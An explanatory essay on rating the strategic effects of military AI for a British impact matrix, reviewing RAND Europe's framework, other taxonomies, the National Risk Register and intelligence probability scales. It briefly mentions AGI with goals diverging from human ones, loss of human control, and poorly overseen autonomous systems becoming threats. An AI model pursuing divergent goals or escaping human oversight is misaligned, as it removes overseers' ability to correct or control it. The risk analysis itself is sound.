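# Rating the national and international effects of military AI

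## What is being assessed, and at which level

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces or armed groups use. It includes logistics software, tools that help officers choose targets, and weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. Governments and policy analysts try to judge how it affects individual states and relations between states. They often record their judgements in an impact matrix, a table that lists effects in rows, with a rating of how serious each could be.

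One system can have effects of very different sizes. Software that sifts intelligence and proposes targets, for example, saves time for the officers planning a particular strike. An army that uses it everywhere for months can hit more targets with the same staff, and so becomes stronger. A rival government that sees this may begin to doubt that its own missiles and headquarters would survive an attack, and may act early in the next crisis. A single rating for "AI targeting" would combine the minutes saved in planning with the higher risk of war.

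Armed forces already use such tools. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), the US military struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran, and AI helped it to synthesise intelligence, prioritise targets and build strike packages. The number of targets indicates the size of the campaign, but not how much of it depended on AI or what other governments concluded from watching.

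### Tactical, operational and strategic effects

Military planners sort effects into three levels. The tactical level covers a single engagement, such as one air strike. The operational level covers a campaign, in which a commander combines many engagements. The strategic level covers national goals and relations between states.

Success at the lower levels does not guarantee success at the higher ones. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research institute RAND Europe for the British government, observes that the United States and the United Kingdom won most of the battles but not all of the wars they have fought since 1945, although they had clear technological superiority in every war.

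Machines also need different strengths at different levels. In a dogfight, reaction speed may decide the outcome and jamming may cut the link to a human operator. Both are reasons to give an uncrewed aircraft more autonomy. People usually have time to deliberate about defence investment or campaign planning, where the quality and timing of a decision matter more than speed. The response to a suspected nuclear attack is an exception because it leaves little time to deliberate.

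Cyber operations show how AI might move an effect from one level to another. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that publicly known operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, and that the tightest constraint has been the supply of experts. AI could loosen that constraint. If Sulmeyer is right, an activity that has mostly stayed tactical could gain strategic weight simply because states can do far more of it. McCauley (2026) describes another way AI could have higher-level effects in *Promise or peril?*. AI in decision-support systems (software that analyses information or proposes options for a human who decides) may change how commanders think about violence and targeting, and therefore the norms and thresholds of warfare.

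Black, Eken and their co-authors therefore leave tactical and operational effects out of their study unless those effects could add up to a strategic one. This rule is sensible for a matrix, but it demands more of the analyst. To include faster strikes, for example, the analyst must explain how they would together change a campaign, and how that change would affect what a government can achieve or what its rivals do.

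Strategic impacts can be national, international or both. A national impact is an effect on one state's society, economy, armed forces or ability to reach its goals. An international impact is an effect on the relations, balance of power or rules among states and other actors. Software that keeps more British fighter aircraft ready to fly has a national impact. It also has an international impact if it leads Russia to revise its view of what NATO can do.

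Suppose analysts in London have to make such an assessment for the United Kingdom, looking ahead to 2031. The ratings in this example are illustrative, with reasons given, and no government has endorsed them. The analysts would probably start from the RAND Europe study, because it was designed for the same customer and level.

### How RAND Europe made its study

The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office jointly commissioned the work in March 2024. They thought most existing research dealt with the tactical level or with non-military topics such as AI safety. They wanted a first exploration of strategic risks and opportunities to inform British engagement with other countries.

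The team had four weeks. A library search produced a longlist of 1,500 sources, and the researchers read about 200 of them. In interviews of up to an hour each, they spoke to more than 50 officials and experts from government, NATO, the United Nations, universities, think tanks, defence companies and AI firms. They also drew on seven workshops or webinars and two parliamentary inquiries, and compared how nine countries, including China and Russia, approach regulating military AI.

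This kind of evidence is good for collecting plausible effects and the reasoning behind them. It is much weaker on how large or probable those effects are, because an interviewee's concern doesn't measure either. Most interviewees worked for British organisations, some of them companies with a commercial interest in defence AI, and the published list includes no Chinese or Russian institution. The study's findings on how China or Russia would react therefore come from the literature and outsiders' judgement.

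The team looked for an existing framework but found none that was comprehensive or generally accepted, so they built their own. They used the broad definition in the British defence AI strategy of 2022, which describes AI as a family of general-purpose technologies that may let machines do tasks normally requiring human or biological intelligence. The term "general-purpose" groups AI with electricity and the combustion engine, which changed many sectors at once. This breadth makes AI's military effects hard to separate from its civilian ones. For example, if AI disrupted the labour market and tax revenue fell, the defence budget would be affected even if the armed forces did not use AI.

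The study also treats AI as a "socio-technical system", meaning its effects depend on the people and organisations around it as well as on the software. Two armies could buy the same tool and get different results if one has usable data and trained staff and the other has neither.

### Potential and propensity

For effects on a single state, the framework relies on an idea from an earlier project. Black, Dascalu and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic advantage in a competitive age*, used twelve historical cases to work out what the British government should mean by "strategic advantage". On their definition, a state holds such an advantage when it is more likely than others to achieve its objectives in a given contest, crisis or conflict. They then split the sources of advantage in two:

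- **Potential** is raw capacity, such as resources, population, geography and the size of the economy.
- **Propensity** is the ability to turn that capacity into results. It depends on how efficient the state is and how dynamic its industry, universities and wider society are.

A state's performance is what it achieves in a particular contest, which also depends on its opponents and on luck. The 2023 study describes propensity as the percentage of its potential that a state manages to use, but this is a way of thinking about propensity, and nobody has calculated the percentage. One historical case that illustrates the idea is Algeria's war of independence, in which the National Liberation Front overcame French military superiority by building political legitimacy.

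The 2024 study traces AI's effect on potential through society, the economy, the defence enterprise (the ministry, the armed forces and the arms industry) and military capability. Autonomous systems could give a military more mass, meaning more forces and weapons, and predictive maintenance could keep more of its equipment available. But a ministry may become dependent on a foreign supplier if it adopts AI too quickly, or fall behind if it does so too slowly.

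Propensity covers how a state makes strategy, coordinates it across government and with allies, and carries it out by diplomatic, informational, military and economic means. It also covers the signals the state sends and how well it reads those of others. Decision-support tools could help officials test a plan against an opponent's likely replies. They could also pass on errors, or data that the opponent has corrupted, since any rival will treat such tools as a target.

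Distinguishing a military's potential from its government's progress towards its goals is useful when a system increases one and reduces the other. Targeting software that doubles the number of strikes an army can make adds to its potential. But if the government misjudges how its rival will interpret those strikes, and the war widens against its wishes, the added strikes have left the government further from its goal even though its army is stronger.

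Not every gain will last until 2031. Black and colleagues expect a lead to last longer in purpose-built military software, such as battle-management systems, because the algorithms stay classified and are hard to infer from outside. Commercial technology spreads faster. Since February 2022, Russian and Ukrainian forces have quickly copied each other's tactics for commercial drones. A British lead in cheap drones in 2027 might therefore give little advantage four years later.

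Council on Geostrategy's *What is strategic advantage?* defines advantage more narrowly than RAND does. It reserves the term for whatever lets a country use its means to greater effect, and excludes national strengths such as a bigger economy or a stronger navy. A larger drone fleet would therefore not be an advantage in itself. This definition keeps an assessor from listing everything AI affects, but it leaves nowhere to record a plain increase in military power, which rivals will certainly notice, so RAND's wider definition is more practical for a matrix of national effects.

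### Change in the international system

Black and colleagues identify three ways military AI can change the international system. They call these "systems", "systemic" and "interaction" change. The names are easy to confuse, so it is simpler to describe each by what changes.

AI can change the relative power of states, firms and armed groups. Computing power, data and skilled people become sources of national strength, giving states that have them an advantage over those that do not. Technology firms gain influence over how governments regulate and use their products, and armed groups may acquire capabilities that only states once had.

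Military AI can also change the institutions, laws and norms that govern the international system. Traditional arms control relies on counting and inspecting objects, but software is difficult to count. States may come to accept different degrees of human control over weapons, and so shape the laws of war in different ways. But AI might also help inspectors verify treaties.

Finally, AI can change what actors compete or cooperate over, how intensely, and by what methods. The study reviews factors that earlier RAND research had linked to more or less intense competition, and concludes that the net effect is uncertain. Many of the experts expected more rivalry and conflict, while others hoped that a shared fear of accidental escalation would lead rivals to negotiate. Both groups had to account for disputes that would exist without AI, such as those over Ukraine and Taiwan.

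The framework also divides the effects by type of competition and by type of actor. The types of competition range from alliance-building, through hostile acts short of war, deterrence, crisis, and conventional and nuclear war, to peacemaking. The actors are superpowers, middle powers and small states, democracies and autocracies, and non-state actors from companies to terrorist groups. The targeting software from the opening example could appear in every part of this scheme. The entries below are illustrations for the British case.

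| Part of the framework | Possible effect of British targeting software by 2031 |
|---|---|
| Potential | The army can strike more targets with the same number of staff |
| Propensity | Commanders get options sooner, but ministers may misjudge how a rival reads the strikes |
| Actors | The company that supplies the software gains a say in how Britain fights |
| Governance | Allies adopt different rules on human approval of targets |
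| Interactions | A rival that fears for its headquarters prepares to act earlier in a crisis |
| Type of competition | The software may deter an attack in peacetime and add to the pressure to strike first in a crisis |
| Type of actor | A superpower can build its own version; a small state may have to buy one and depend on the seller |

Effects at one level also influence effects at another. The study describes a vicious circle in which poor economic growth limits British spending on AI, authoritarian states pull ahead, and hostile actors use AI for disinformation against British institutions and markets. The resulting political turmoil hampers action on climate change. Climate change then drives conflict and migration and disrupts supply chains, which harms growth again. The study also describes a virtuous circle in which better decisions make defence spending more effective, stronger deterrence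 supports stability and prosperity, and the British technology sector attracts more money and talent.

The study rightly describes these diagrams as illustrative and simplified. Each link is plausible, but the study does not estimate how strong any of them is, and a chain of five or six uncertain steps is a poor basis for a forecast. Analysts can instead use it as a warning that rows in a matrix are seldom independent.

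Other frameworks divide the subject differently. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026) examines the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber attack and cyber defence. It is a better guide to how AI changes fighting, and an assessor can use it as evidence on military capability, but it is not designed to capture effects on treaties, alliances or a government's fear of its neighbour.

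### What the study leaves open

Black and colleagues did their work in a month, and they call the framework "tentative" and the findings a basis for further research, "not as definitive answers". They count "deep uncertainty" about AI's impacts among their most important findings. They therefore rated the ten priority issues they selected only by how bad each could be, on a three-step scale, and did not estimate likelihoods. They did not work out which countries are best placed to gain from military AI, a comparison they considered urgent but beyond their scope. The remaining work they list includes mapping the links between risks, playing out scenarios in wargames, and testing their proposed policy toolkit against possible failures.

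The British government published RAND Europe's study in October 2024 as an independent report, so it informs official policy but does not state it. Its interviews date from March and April 2024. RAND Europe deliberately avoided tying the categories to the AI models of the day, so they have aged better than the examples.

James Black, who led the study, returned to the subject two years later in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black, 2026). The chapter again assesses effects at the strategic level and treats AI as a family of technologies whose effects depend on organisation, culture and doctrine. It gives more prominence to what makes a country competitive, including effective governance and regulation as well as access to talent, data and computing power. An analyst can track these from year to year more easily than "advantage".

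Black's treatment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks, has also changed. The 2024 study listed the prospect of AGI, and of its goals diverging from human ones, among its priority issues. The 2026 chapter discusses the race to build AGI as a danger to international peace in its own right. This change is useful for an assessment that runs to 2031, because racing can make governments fear one another whether or not any of them achieves AGI. However, the chapter is not independent confirmation of the earlier framework, and analysts in London would still have to decide which effects deserve a row.

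## Choosing which effects to rate

Before they rate anything, the analysts in London need a list of effects, each worded so that two people would understand the same thing by it. They can draw up the list in four steps:

1. Decide whose interests count, and by what date an effect has to appear.
2. Trace each use of AI to a military change, and that change to a strategic effect.
3. Place the effect at the level where the harm or gain falls.
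4. Strike out duplicates.

The steps sound obvious, but published lists often skip at least one of them.

### Whose interests, and by when

An effect that is good for one state is often bad for another, so a rating has to specify which state it applies to. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, writes for American and allied policymakers. Its *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) lists a Chinese military advantage among five sources of danger. It does not list an American advantage, which planners in Beijing would probably consider the greatest danger.

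The running example uses the interests of the United Kingdom, which include defending its NATO allies. Repression by a foreign government therefore counts only if it reaches Britain, for instance by intimidating exiles there, or if it works against a declared aim of British policy. Analysts can also count harm to the victims in its own right, but they need to decide this at the start because the choice changes the rating.

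The end date of an assessment can exclude an effect from the list. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI has made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040 the field would have made a century of ordinary progress, and submarines that governments had expected to stay hidden might no longer be safe. An assessment that stops at 2031 would miss this effect. But Britain carries all its nuclear weapons on submarines and is already building the next class, so before 2031 it will have to make some decisions that depend on whether submarines can stay hidden.

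In a passage of its 2023 report quoted by the South China Morning Post, CNAS expected most near-term and medium-term changes to be "incremental and narrow", with revolutionary ones possible later. AI has advanced quickly since then, so it would be unwise to assume that "later" means after 2031. The analysts can therefore use the matrix for effects that could appear by the end of 2031 and keep a watch list of later ones that need a decision before then. Similarly, in the RAND Europe study, Black and colleagues chose issues that could do significant or severe harm in the short to medium term, and added potentially catastrophic ones further off because an international response takes so long to prepare.

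### From a use of AI to a strategic effect

Each candidate row begins as a use of AI. The analysts include it in the list only if they can trace it to a strategic effect.

Suppose British forces use the targeting software to find Russian mobile headquarters. The chain might run as follows:

- **Use:** The software combines satellite images, drone video and intercepted radio signals, and flags a group of vehicles as a probable headquarters.
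- **Military change:** British and allied forces can hit the headquarters with long-range missiles before it moves. Russia responds with decoys and false data, so the gain in war is smaller than the gain in trials.
- **Effect on Britain:** NATO's promise to defeat an attack becomes more believable, which helps the British government to deter one.
- **Effect between states:** Russian leaders fear losing control of their forces early in a war, and prepare to act sooner in a crisis.

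The military change is the hardest link to judge. Black and colleagues describe a contest in which each side uses AI to find the other's command posts while trying to corrupt the data the other's AI depends on. They do not settle which side would gain the advantage. They also advise armed forces to keep methods that work without AI, in case an opponent disables the software.

There is some evidence for the last link. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a government may see strikes on command posts or sensors as an attempt to weaken its nuclear forces, even if the attacker had only conventional aims. Black and colleagues also point to wargames, at RAND and elsewhere, that suggested crises could escalate rapidly when one side feared that AI had given the other a decisive advantage. Wargames can show how such a fear might affect decisions, but they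 can't establish how often it would do so in a real crisis.

The chain produces a national gain and an international danger, and each belongs in its own row. The row depends on where the harm falls, which may not be where the problem starts. *AI and International Security*, by Puscas, published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in 2023, describes a scenario in which a reconnaissance drone is flying near a disputed border. Its navigation software fails over a cluttered landscape of mountains, lakes and settlements, and the drone strays into the neighbouring country's airspace at a tense moment. The neighbour may take this for an attack and open fire. The fault lies in one aircraft, but the harm falls on relations between two states, so the analysts would enter it under escalation. Puscas also mentions logistics software that sends supplies to the wrong place. An army can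 usually correct that, so it would not normally get a row in a strategic matrix.

### The ten issues in RAND Europe's study

Black and colleagues arrived at ten priority issues. This table uses their groups and issues and adds illustrative gains and losses for the British case.

| Group | Issue | Possible gain for the UK | Possible loss for the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | Economic disruption and warfare | Higher productivity, and so more money for defence | Job losses; attacks on financial markets |
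| National | Information manipulation | Better understanding of foreign audiences | Deepfakes that damage trust or mislead ministers |
| National | Defence productivity, mass and lethality | More equipment ready for use | Dependence on foreign suppliers |
| International, by type of actor | Erosion of international rules and institutions | A chance to shape new rules | Conflicting views of what the law allows |
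| International, by type of actor | AI-enabled repression and its export | None obvious | Stronger authoritarian rivals |
| International, by type of actor | Empowerment of non-state actors | Better analysis for counter-terrorism | Armed groups with cheap drones or, at worst, biological weapons |
| International, by type of conflict | Offence-defence balance | Automated cyber defence | Cheap drones that threaten expensive ships |
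| International, by type of conflict | Escalation | Better intelligence on a rival's intentions | Misread signals and less time to correct them |
| International, by type of conflict | Nuclear deterrence | More accurate early warning | False alarms; fear of a disarming strike |
| Wider trend | AGI whose goals may diverge from human ones | New strategies for deterring attack | Loss of human control |

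The team picked the issues that came up most prominently in its interviews and reading, and that experts found most worrying. This was reasonable for a four-week study, but choosing issues by prominence is likely to repeat a bias that the team itself criticizes. Black and colleagues complain that discussion of military AI concentrates on killer robots and extinction, and neglects uses away from the fighting, such as procurement, logistics and personnel management, which they consider no less significant. Their table puts these everyday uses in the same row as lethality, where a reader could easily overlook them.

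The grouping also depends on the analyst's country. The study lists repression as an international issue, although it takes place inside a country. This makes sense from a British perspective, where the concern is whether AI strengthens authoritarian governments against democratic ones and whether authoritarian governments sell the tools abroad. An analyst working for a country whose own government might use those tools would move the row to the national group.

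Black and colleagues included AGI as a "macro-trend" because it was prominent in the debate, although it is not exclusively military. Most of its effects would also fall under the other rows. For example, the Federation of American Scientists argues that leaders who expect a rival to gain a permanent lead in AI may relax their own safety limits or try to disrupt the rival's data centres before the lead appears, and both are effects on escalation. The analysts could therefore leave AGI out of the rows and ask how each rating would change if governments came to believe, before 2031, that it was near.

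### Economy, information and rules

Three of the ten issues need only a short explanation.

Black and colleagues put economic disruption and economic warfare in one row. Disruption can occur without an enemy. Automation may put people out of work, or algorithmic trading may make markets more volatile. Economic warfare is deliberate. An attacker could use deepfakes to start a market panic, or tamper with the models that make automated trades. For Britain, the row could read "change in national prosperity that affects what the government can spend or do", with both causes listed under it. That wording would also cover the possibility that AI makes the country richer.

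Information manipulation covers the use of AI to produce convincing false text, images, video or voices. A hostile state might use it to interfere in an election or weaken public willingness to support a war. Such material could also mislead ministers in a crisis, when they have little time to check it, and this risk overlaps with escalation. In a study of the security effects of civilian AI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) found that generative AI has been speeding up the pollution of the information environment and contributing to a loss of trust in public discourse and political institutions. It also reported that experts disagree about how likely and how severe the dangers from civilian AI are.

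The erosion of international rules concerns the laws of war, arms control and bodies such as the United Nations. States may reach incompatible legal views on autonomous weapons, and middle powers such as Britain may have to choose between the superpowers' rival systems.

Recent events point in both directions. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, which let states submit views on its opportunities as well as its risks (UNIDIR, 2025). According to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, the UN secretary-general published a first report on the subject in 2025, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026. But the mandate of the expert group on autonomous weapons also ends in 2026, and SIPRI lists the start of formal negotiations on a new instrument among the unsettled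 questions. More meetings do not necessarily produce more rules, so the row should measure whether states accept and follow limits.

### Other ways to divide the subject

Black and colleagues mostly sort effects by where they fall. The CNAS report of 2023 sorts them by cause. It considers how military AI could raise the risk of armed conflict, or the threat of nuclear war, between the United States and China, and describes five "pathways", meaning causal links:

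- improvements in separate capabilities that together give China a military edge;
- effects on decision-making and information;
- uncrewed autonomous systems;
- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance;
- command, control and communications.

The five pathways are useful for making an analyst explain how a technology could lead to war, but they overlap too much to make good rows in a matrix. Software that finds headquarters, for example, fits under intelligence, command and decision-making, and if China had it, it would also add to China's military edge, so the matrix could count it four times. The focus on war also leaves out economic disruption and repression, except where they make war more likely. For London, the largest omission is Russia, although the report is part of a series on American competition with both China and Russia (CNAS, 2025).

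Puscas designed the UNIDIR taxonomy to help states agree on confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information to reduce mistrust. The taxonomy has two clusters of three risks. The risks of the technology are safety failures, cyberattacks on AI systems, and mistakes in how people work with those systems. The risks to global security are miscalculation, escalation, and proliferation (the spread of weapons or AI tools to more actors).

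The technical cluster fills a gap in RAND Europe's list, which has no row for unreliable software. Puscas gives the example of an algorithm that has learned from thousands of pictures of ships but still misses one in unusual weather. Failures like this cause strategic effects, so the analysts can use the cluster as a checklist when they trace their causal chains. The taxonomy is less useful for rating national power, since it has no category for economic strength or repression. It also puts nuclear risk under escalation, which hides the difference between a border clash and a nuclear exchange.

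Two more recent schemes date from 2026. One, by the Federation of American Scientists, drew on workshops with more than 300 participants and treats risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability multiplied by consequence. Threat means the actors who could cause harm, with their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence means the resulting harm. The federation uses the formula to organise an argument and does not put numbers into it. It sorts harm by size, by duration, and by how deeply it reaches into a society and how hard it is to repair. It also identifies four ways in which AI could make a crisis less stable: governments misinterpret events, have less time to decide, let a conflict spread between domains (such as from cyber to conventional force), and take steps they cannot reverse.

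Vulnerability is the most useful of these ideas for the British list because it prompts the analysts to record which British weakness makes an effect possible, such as dependence on a commercial data centre whose power an enemy could cut. The organisation concedes that its three factors become hard to separate if AI systems grow more autonomous, because a poorly overseen system could itself become a threat.

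Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI propose three pathways: changes in a state's ability to project force and deter attack, in the resources behind its national power, and in its understanding of its competitors. They include possible gains, such as better diplomacy, and ask whether computing power will become a decisive national resource. But they deliberately leave out narrow targeting tools and the effects of AI on human perception and trust, and the British example depends on both. Neither scheme is a good replacement for RAND Europe's ten issues, so the analysts can keep those issues as the basis for their rows and use the other schemes to check the causes.

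### Faults to correct before rating

Some of the listed effects cause others. Puscas notes that miscalculation can be a forerunner of escalation, and Black and colleagues call the offence-defence balance, escalation and nuclear deterrence "interlinked", although they wanted categories that overlapped as little as possible. Similarly, Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry* examines four areas of the contest between the United States and China, and argues that nobody can treat them independently because they share one underlying technology.

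To test whether two linked effects need separate rows, analysts can imagine that the earlier one never happens. If AI left the offence-defence balance unchanged, a stray drone could still start a clash, so escalation keeps its own row. Miscalculation's main strategic harm is that it leads governments into conflict, so the analysts would list it in the British matrix as a cause under escalation and delete its separate row. Where they keep both rows, they should note the link, because adding the two ratings later could count one danger twice.

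Another fault is listing risks without opportunities. This suits Puscas's purpose, but a defence ministry also has to know what it would lose by holding back. Black and colleagues say that many of their issues could turn out to be opportunities, but their rating table measures only the potential for disadvantage or catastrophe. The analysts can avoid this by wording each row neutrally, as "change in" something, and recording gains and losses separately. A single net figure would hide cases such as the software that finds headquarters, which strengthens deterrence in peacetime but adds to the danger in a crisis.

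Finally, a matrix limited to military software would leave out civilian AI, which also affects what armed forces can do and afford. SIPRI notes, for example, that the open release of highly capable general-purpose models could change how countries compete in military technology. Companies' decisions matter too. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed over usage policies, which the Federation of American Scientists cites as evidence of gaps between a system's builders and its users.

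Including all civilian AI would make the matrix unmanageable. A workable rule is to include a civilian use only if analysts can show that it affects the armed forces, a government's decisions about conflict, or the resources available for defence. Black and colleagues similarly excluded ordinary AI-assisted crime as a police matter but included criminal groups strong enough to challenge a fragile state. Under this rule, the matrix would include a campaign of fraudulent AI-written emails against the staff of a naval dockyard, but not an AI-written email that cheats a pensioner.

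## Setting scales for impact, likelihood and confidence

Once the analysts in London have agreed on their rows, they have to rate each one for impact, likelihood and confidence. Impact is how good or bad the effect would be, likelihood is how probable it is, and confidence is how good the evidence is for both judgements. The three ratings can differ widely. Analysts might be sure that AI will make reconnaissance drones a little cheaper but have very little idea whether it will make nuclear war more likely, although that would matter far more.

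### RAND Europe's three levels of impact

Black and colleagues defined their three levels of impact as follows:

- **Significant:** the issue could put a country at a disadvantage in sub-threshold competition, meaning hostile activity below open armed conflict, such as sabotage or disinformation.
- **Severe:** it could put a country at a disadvantage in a conventional war.
- **Catastrophic:** it could lead to a catastrophe or threaten a country's existence.

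Each level corresponds to the type of conflict in which a country would feel the harm. This suits a defence ministry, which already plans for those types of conflict, and people can agree on a rating even with little data. But the scale treats escalation oddly, as both a row of its own and a movement between columns. For example, a dispute that starts with the sabotage of undersea cables and ends in a naval battle moves from "significant" to "severe".

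As a result, almost any issue can reach a higher column if the analyst assumes that the conflict escalates. Deepfakes are "significant" if they inflame a dispute over fishing rights, and "catastrophic" if they convince a nuclear-armed government that it is under attack. Two analysts who agree about deepfakes could still rate them differently because they made different assumptions about escalation. To prevent this, they can write down the course of events they are assuming before they pick a level.

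The levels are also a poor guide to the size of an effect. Losing one frigate and losing the whole war are both disadvantages in conventional war. A financial panic that cost Britain tens of billions of pounds in peacetime might rate only as "significant", and so might a minor disinformation campaign. "Disadvantage" also compares a country with its opponent, so a change that made war equally deadlier for both sides might not count as "severe".

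In their discussion of the ratings, Black and colleagues identify the issues with the greatest potential impact as information manipulation, the empowerment of non-state actors, the linked effects on the offence-defence balance, escalation and nuclear deterrence, and the possible arrival of AGI. They rank disruption of domestic politics and the economy, and damage to the international order, lower. They also report significant concern about repression.

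### Why the study has no likelihoods

Black and colleagues considered two ways of setting priorities. When analysts have high confidence in their projections of probability and impact, they can use a risk-based method, which multiplies the two. When they lack that confidence, they can use an uncertainty-based method and look for policies that would turn out tolerably well across many plausible futures. The team thought the uncertainty-based method more promising for now, with detailed risk modelling to follow as evidence improves. They also lacked the time, data and resources for a robust ranking.

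Black and colleagues were reasonable to leave out likelihoods, since an invented figure such as 12% would have looked like a finding. But without likelihoods, readers cannot distinguish a catastrophe that experts half expect from one they think very unlikely, and that difference would matter to a minister who can fund only one programme. Black and colleagues themselves called a fuller assessment an urgent task for government and suggested adding more on AI to national risk registers.

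### How the National Risk Register does it

Britain already has a scale with likelihoods. The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified government assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), it contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. The assessment of each risk has five steps:

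1. The responsible department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event once it has set aside highly unlikely extremes.
2. It estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once within a fixed period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for deliberate attacks, because such threats change faster.
3. It scores the harm in seven areas: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international order.
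4. Experts from inside and outside government challenge the scores.
5. The government plots the result on a matrix of likelihood against impact.

For a deliberate attack, officials weigh the attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability to reach a percentage, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains. Each risk then has one score for likelihood and another for impact. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives these limits for the bands:

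| Score | Likelihood | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

For example, the 2026 edition gives a future pandemic from an unknown pathogen an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 4. The scenario assumes that up to half the population develops symptoms. Unlike RAND Europe's scale, this lets anyone who disagrees with the rating see which assumption to dispute.

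The two scales use the word "significant" differently. The register's impact levels are minor, limited, moderate, significant and catastrophic, so "significant" is the second-highest of five levels there but the lowest of three in RAND Europe's study. An event that kills little more than a thousand people can count as "catastrophic" in the register.

The time limit also affects the score. If the yearly chance of an attack stays constant, a 4% chance over two years becomes about 10% over five, and the risk moves up a band. The British example runs to the end of 2031, so the analysts cannot copy a two-year likelihood from the register into their own matrix.

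The register also mainly scores harm inside Britain, even when the event happens abroad, which limits its use for a study of international effects. The Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK* describes a limited nuclear war between two other states, in which one launches because it wrongly believes an attack is imminent. The scenario includes catastrophic casualties in the region, but most of the consequences listed for Britain are indirect, such as higher food prices, migration and the cost of humanitarian aid. That focus is sensible for emergency planners. An analyst of military AI would also want to record how such a war affected deterrence and relations among the surviving nuclear powers.

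The register does not score AI itself because the government reserves the matrix for "acute" risks, which are discrete emergencies. The government treats AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes security or prosperity. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* assesses AI and 25 other chronic risks through literature reviews, workshops on possible futures and maps of how risks affect one another. It argues that probabilistic scoring works less well for systemic, enduring risks. The government has kept this policy this year. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a written question in February about whether the next register would include scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the government covers AI as a chronic risk.

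So the British government, like RAND Europe, does not put a probability on the effects of AI as a whole. But it does require departments to show how AI and other chronic risks worsen the acute events in the register. The analysts can do the same. They can give a probability to a specific event, such as "By the end of 2031, a British and a Russian drone collide and the two countries exchange fire", but not to a heading such as "Change in escalation".

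### Recording confidence separately

A likelihood estimate of 30% could come from twenty years of accident records or from one afternoon's discussion. The register therefore gives impact and likelihood scores a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions and outside events that could change the result. On the page for an individual risk, lines extending from the plotted point show the uncertainty.

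British intelligence analysts have a more explicit standard. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) fixes the meaning of seven expressions in a "Probability Yardstick":

| Expression | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
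| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

Analysts then add a confidence rating of high, moderate or low, based on how good their information is, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also briefly explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where possible, what would reduce it. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* adds that analysts should distinguish judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions. In the earlier example of British software that finds Russian headquarters, test results might support the claim that the software works, while the claim that Russian leaders would act earlier in a crisis might rest on assumption alone, and the matrix should show that.

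People confuse probability with confidence. ODNI (2024), the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, released a 2019 research paper that describes years of trouble with the distinction. A 2007 directive told analysts to state their confidence but did not define it, so agencies used different criteria. In 2013 a senior official told some of them to state probability and confidence separately, but the confusion continued. The paper also notes that analysts seem to choose "moderate" by default.

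One of its examples shows why likelihood and confidence are hard to separate. An analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that one country will probably invade another tomorrow, but not with low confidence that the invasion is almost certain, because such weak evidence cannot justify near certainty. The British standard has clearer criteria than the American directive of 2007, but it does not remove this overlap. Rapid change in a field lowers an analyst's confidence and should also move the probability away from the extremes. The analysts in London should therefore question any row that combines "almost certain" with low confidence.

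### Cox's case against risk matrices

A risk matrix plots each effect on a grid by likelihood and impact, with the cells coloured from green to red. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, a 2008 article by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, is the best-known critique of this practice.

A small matrix is enough to show his main point. Probability and impact each run from 0 to 1, with a single cut at 0.5. Expected loss is probability multiplied by impact.

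| Risk | Probability | Impact | Expected loss | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.26 | High probability, high impact |
| B | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.49 | Low probability, high impact |

The matrix puts Risk A in the top cell and Risk B in a lower one, although B's expected loss is almost twice A's. A's impact and probability are both just above the cut-offs. B's probability is just below the cut-off, and its near-maximum impact doesn't raise its rating because the matrix scores all impacts above the cut-off the same.

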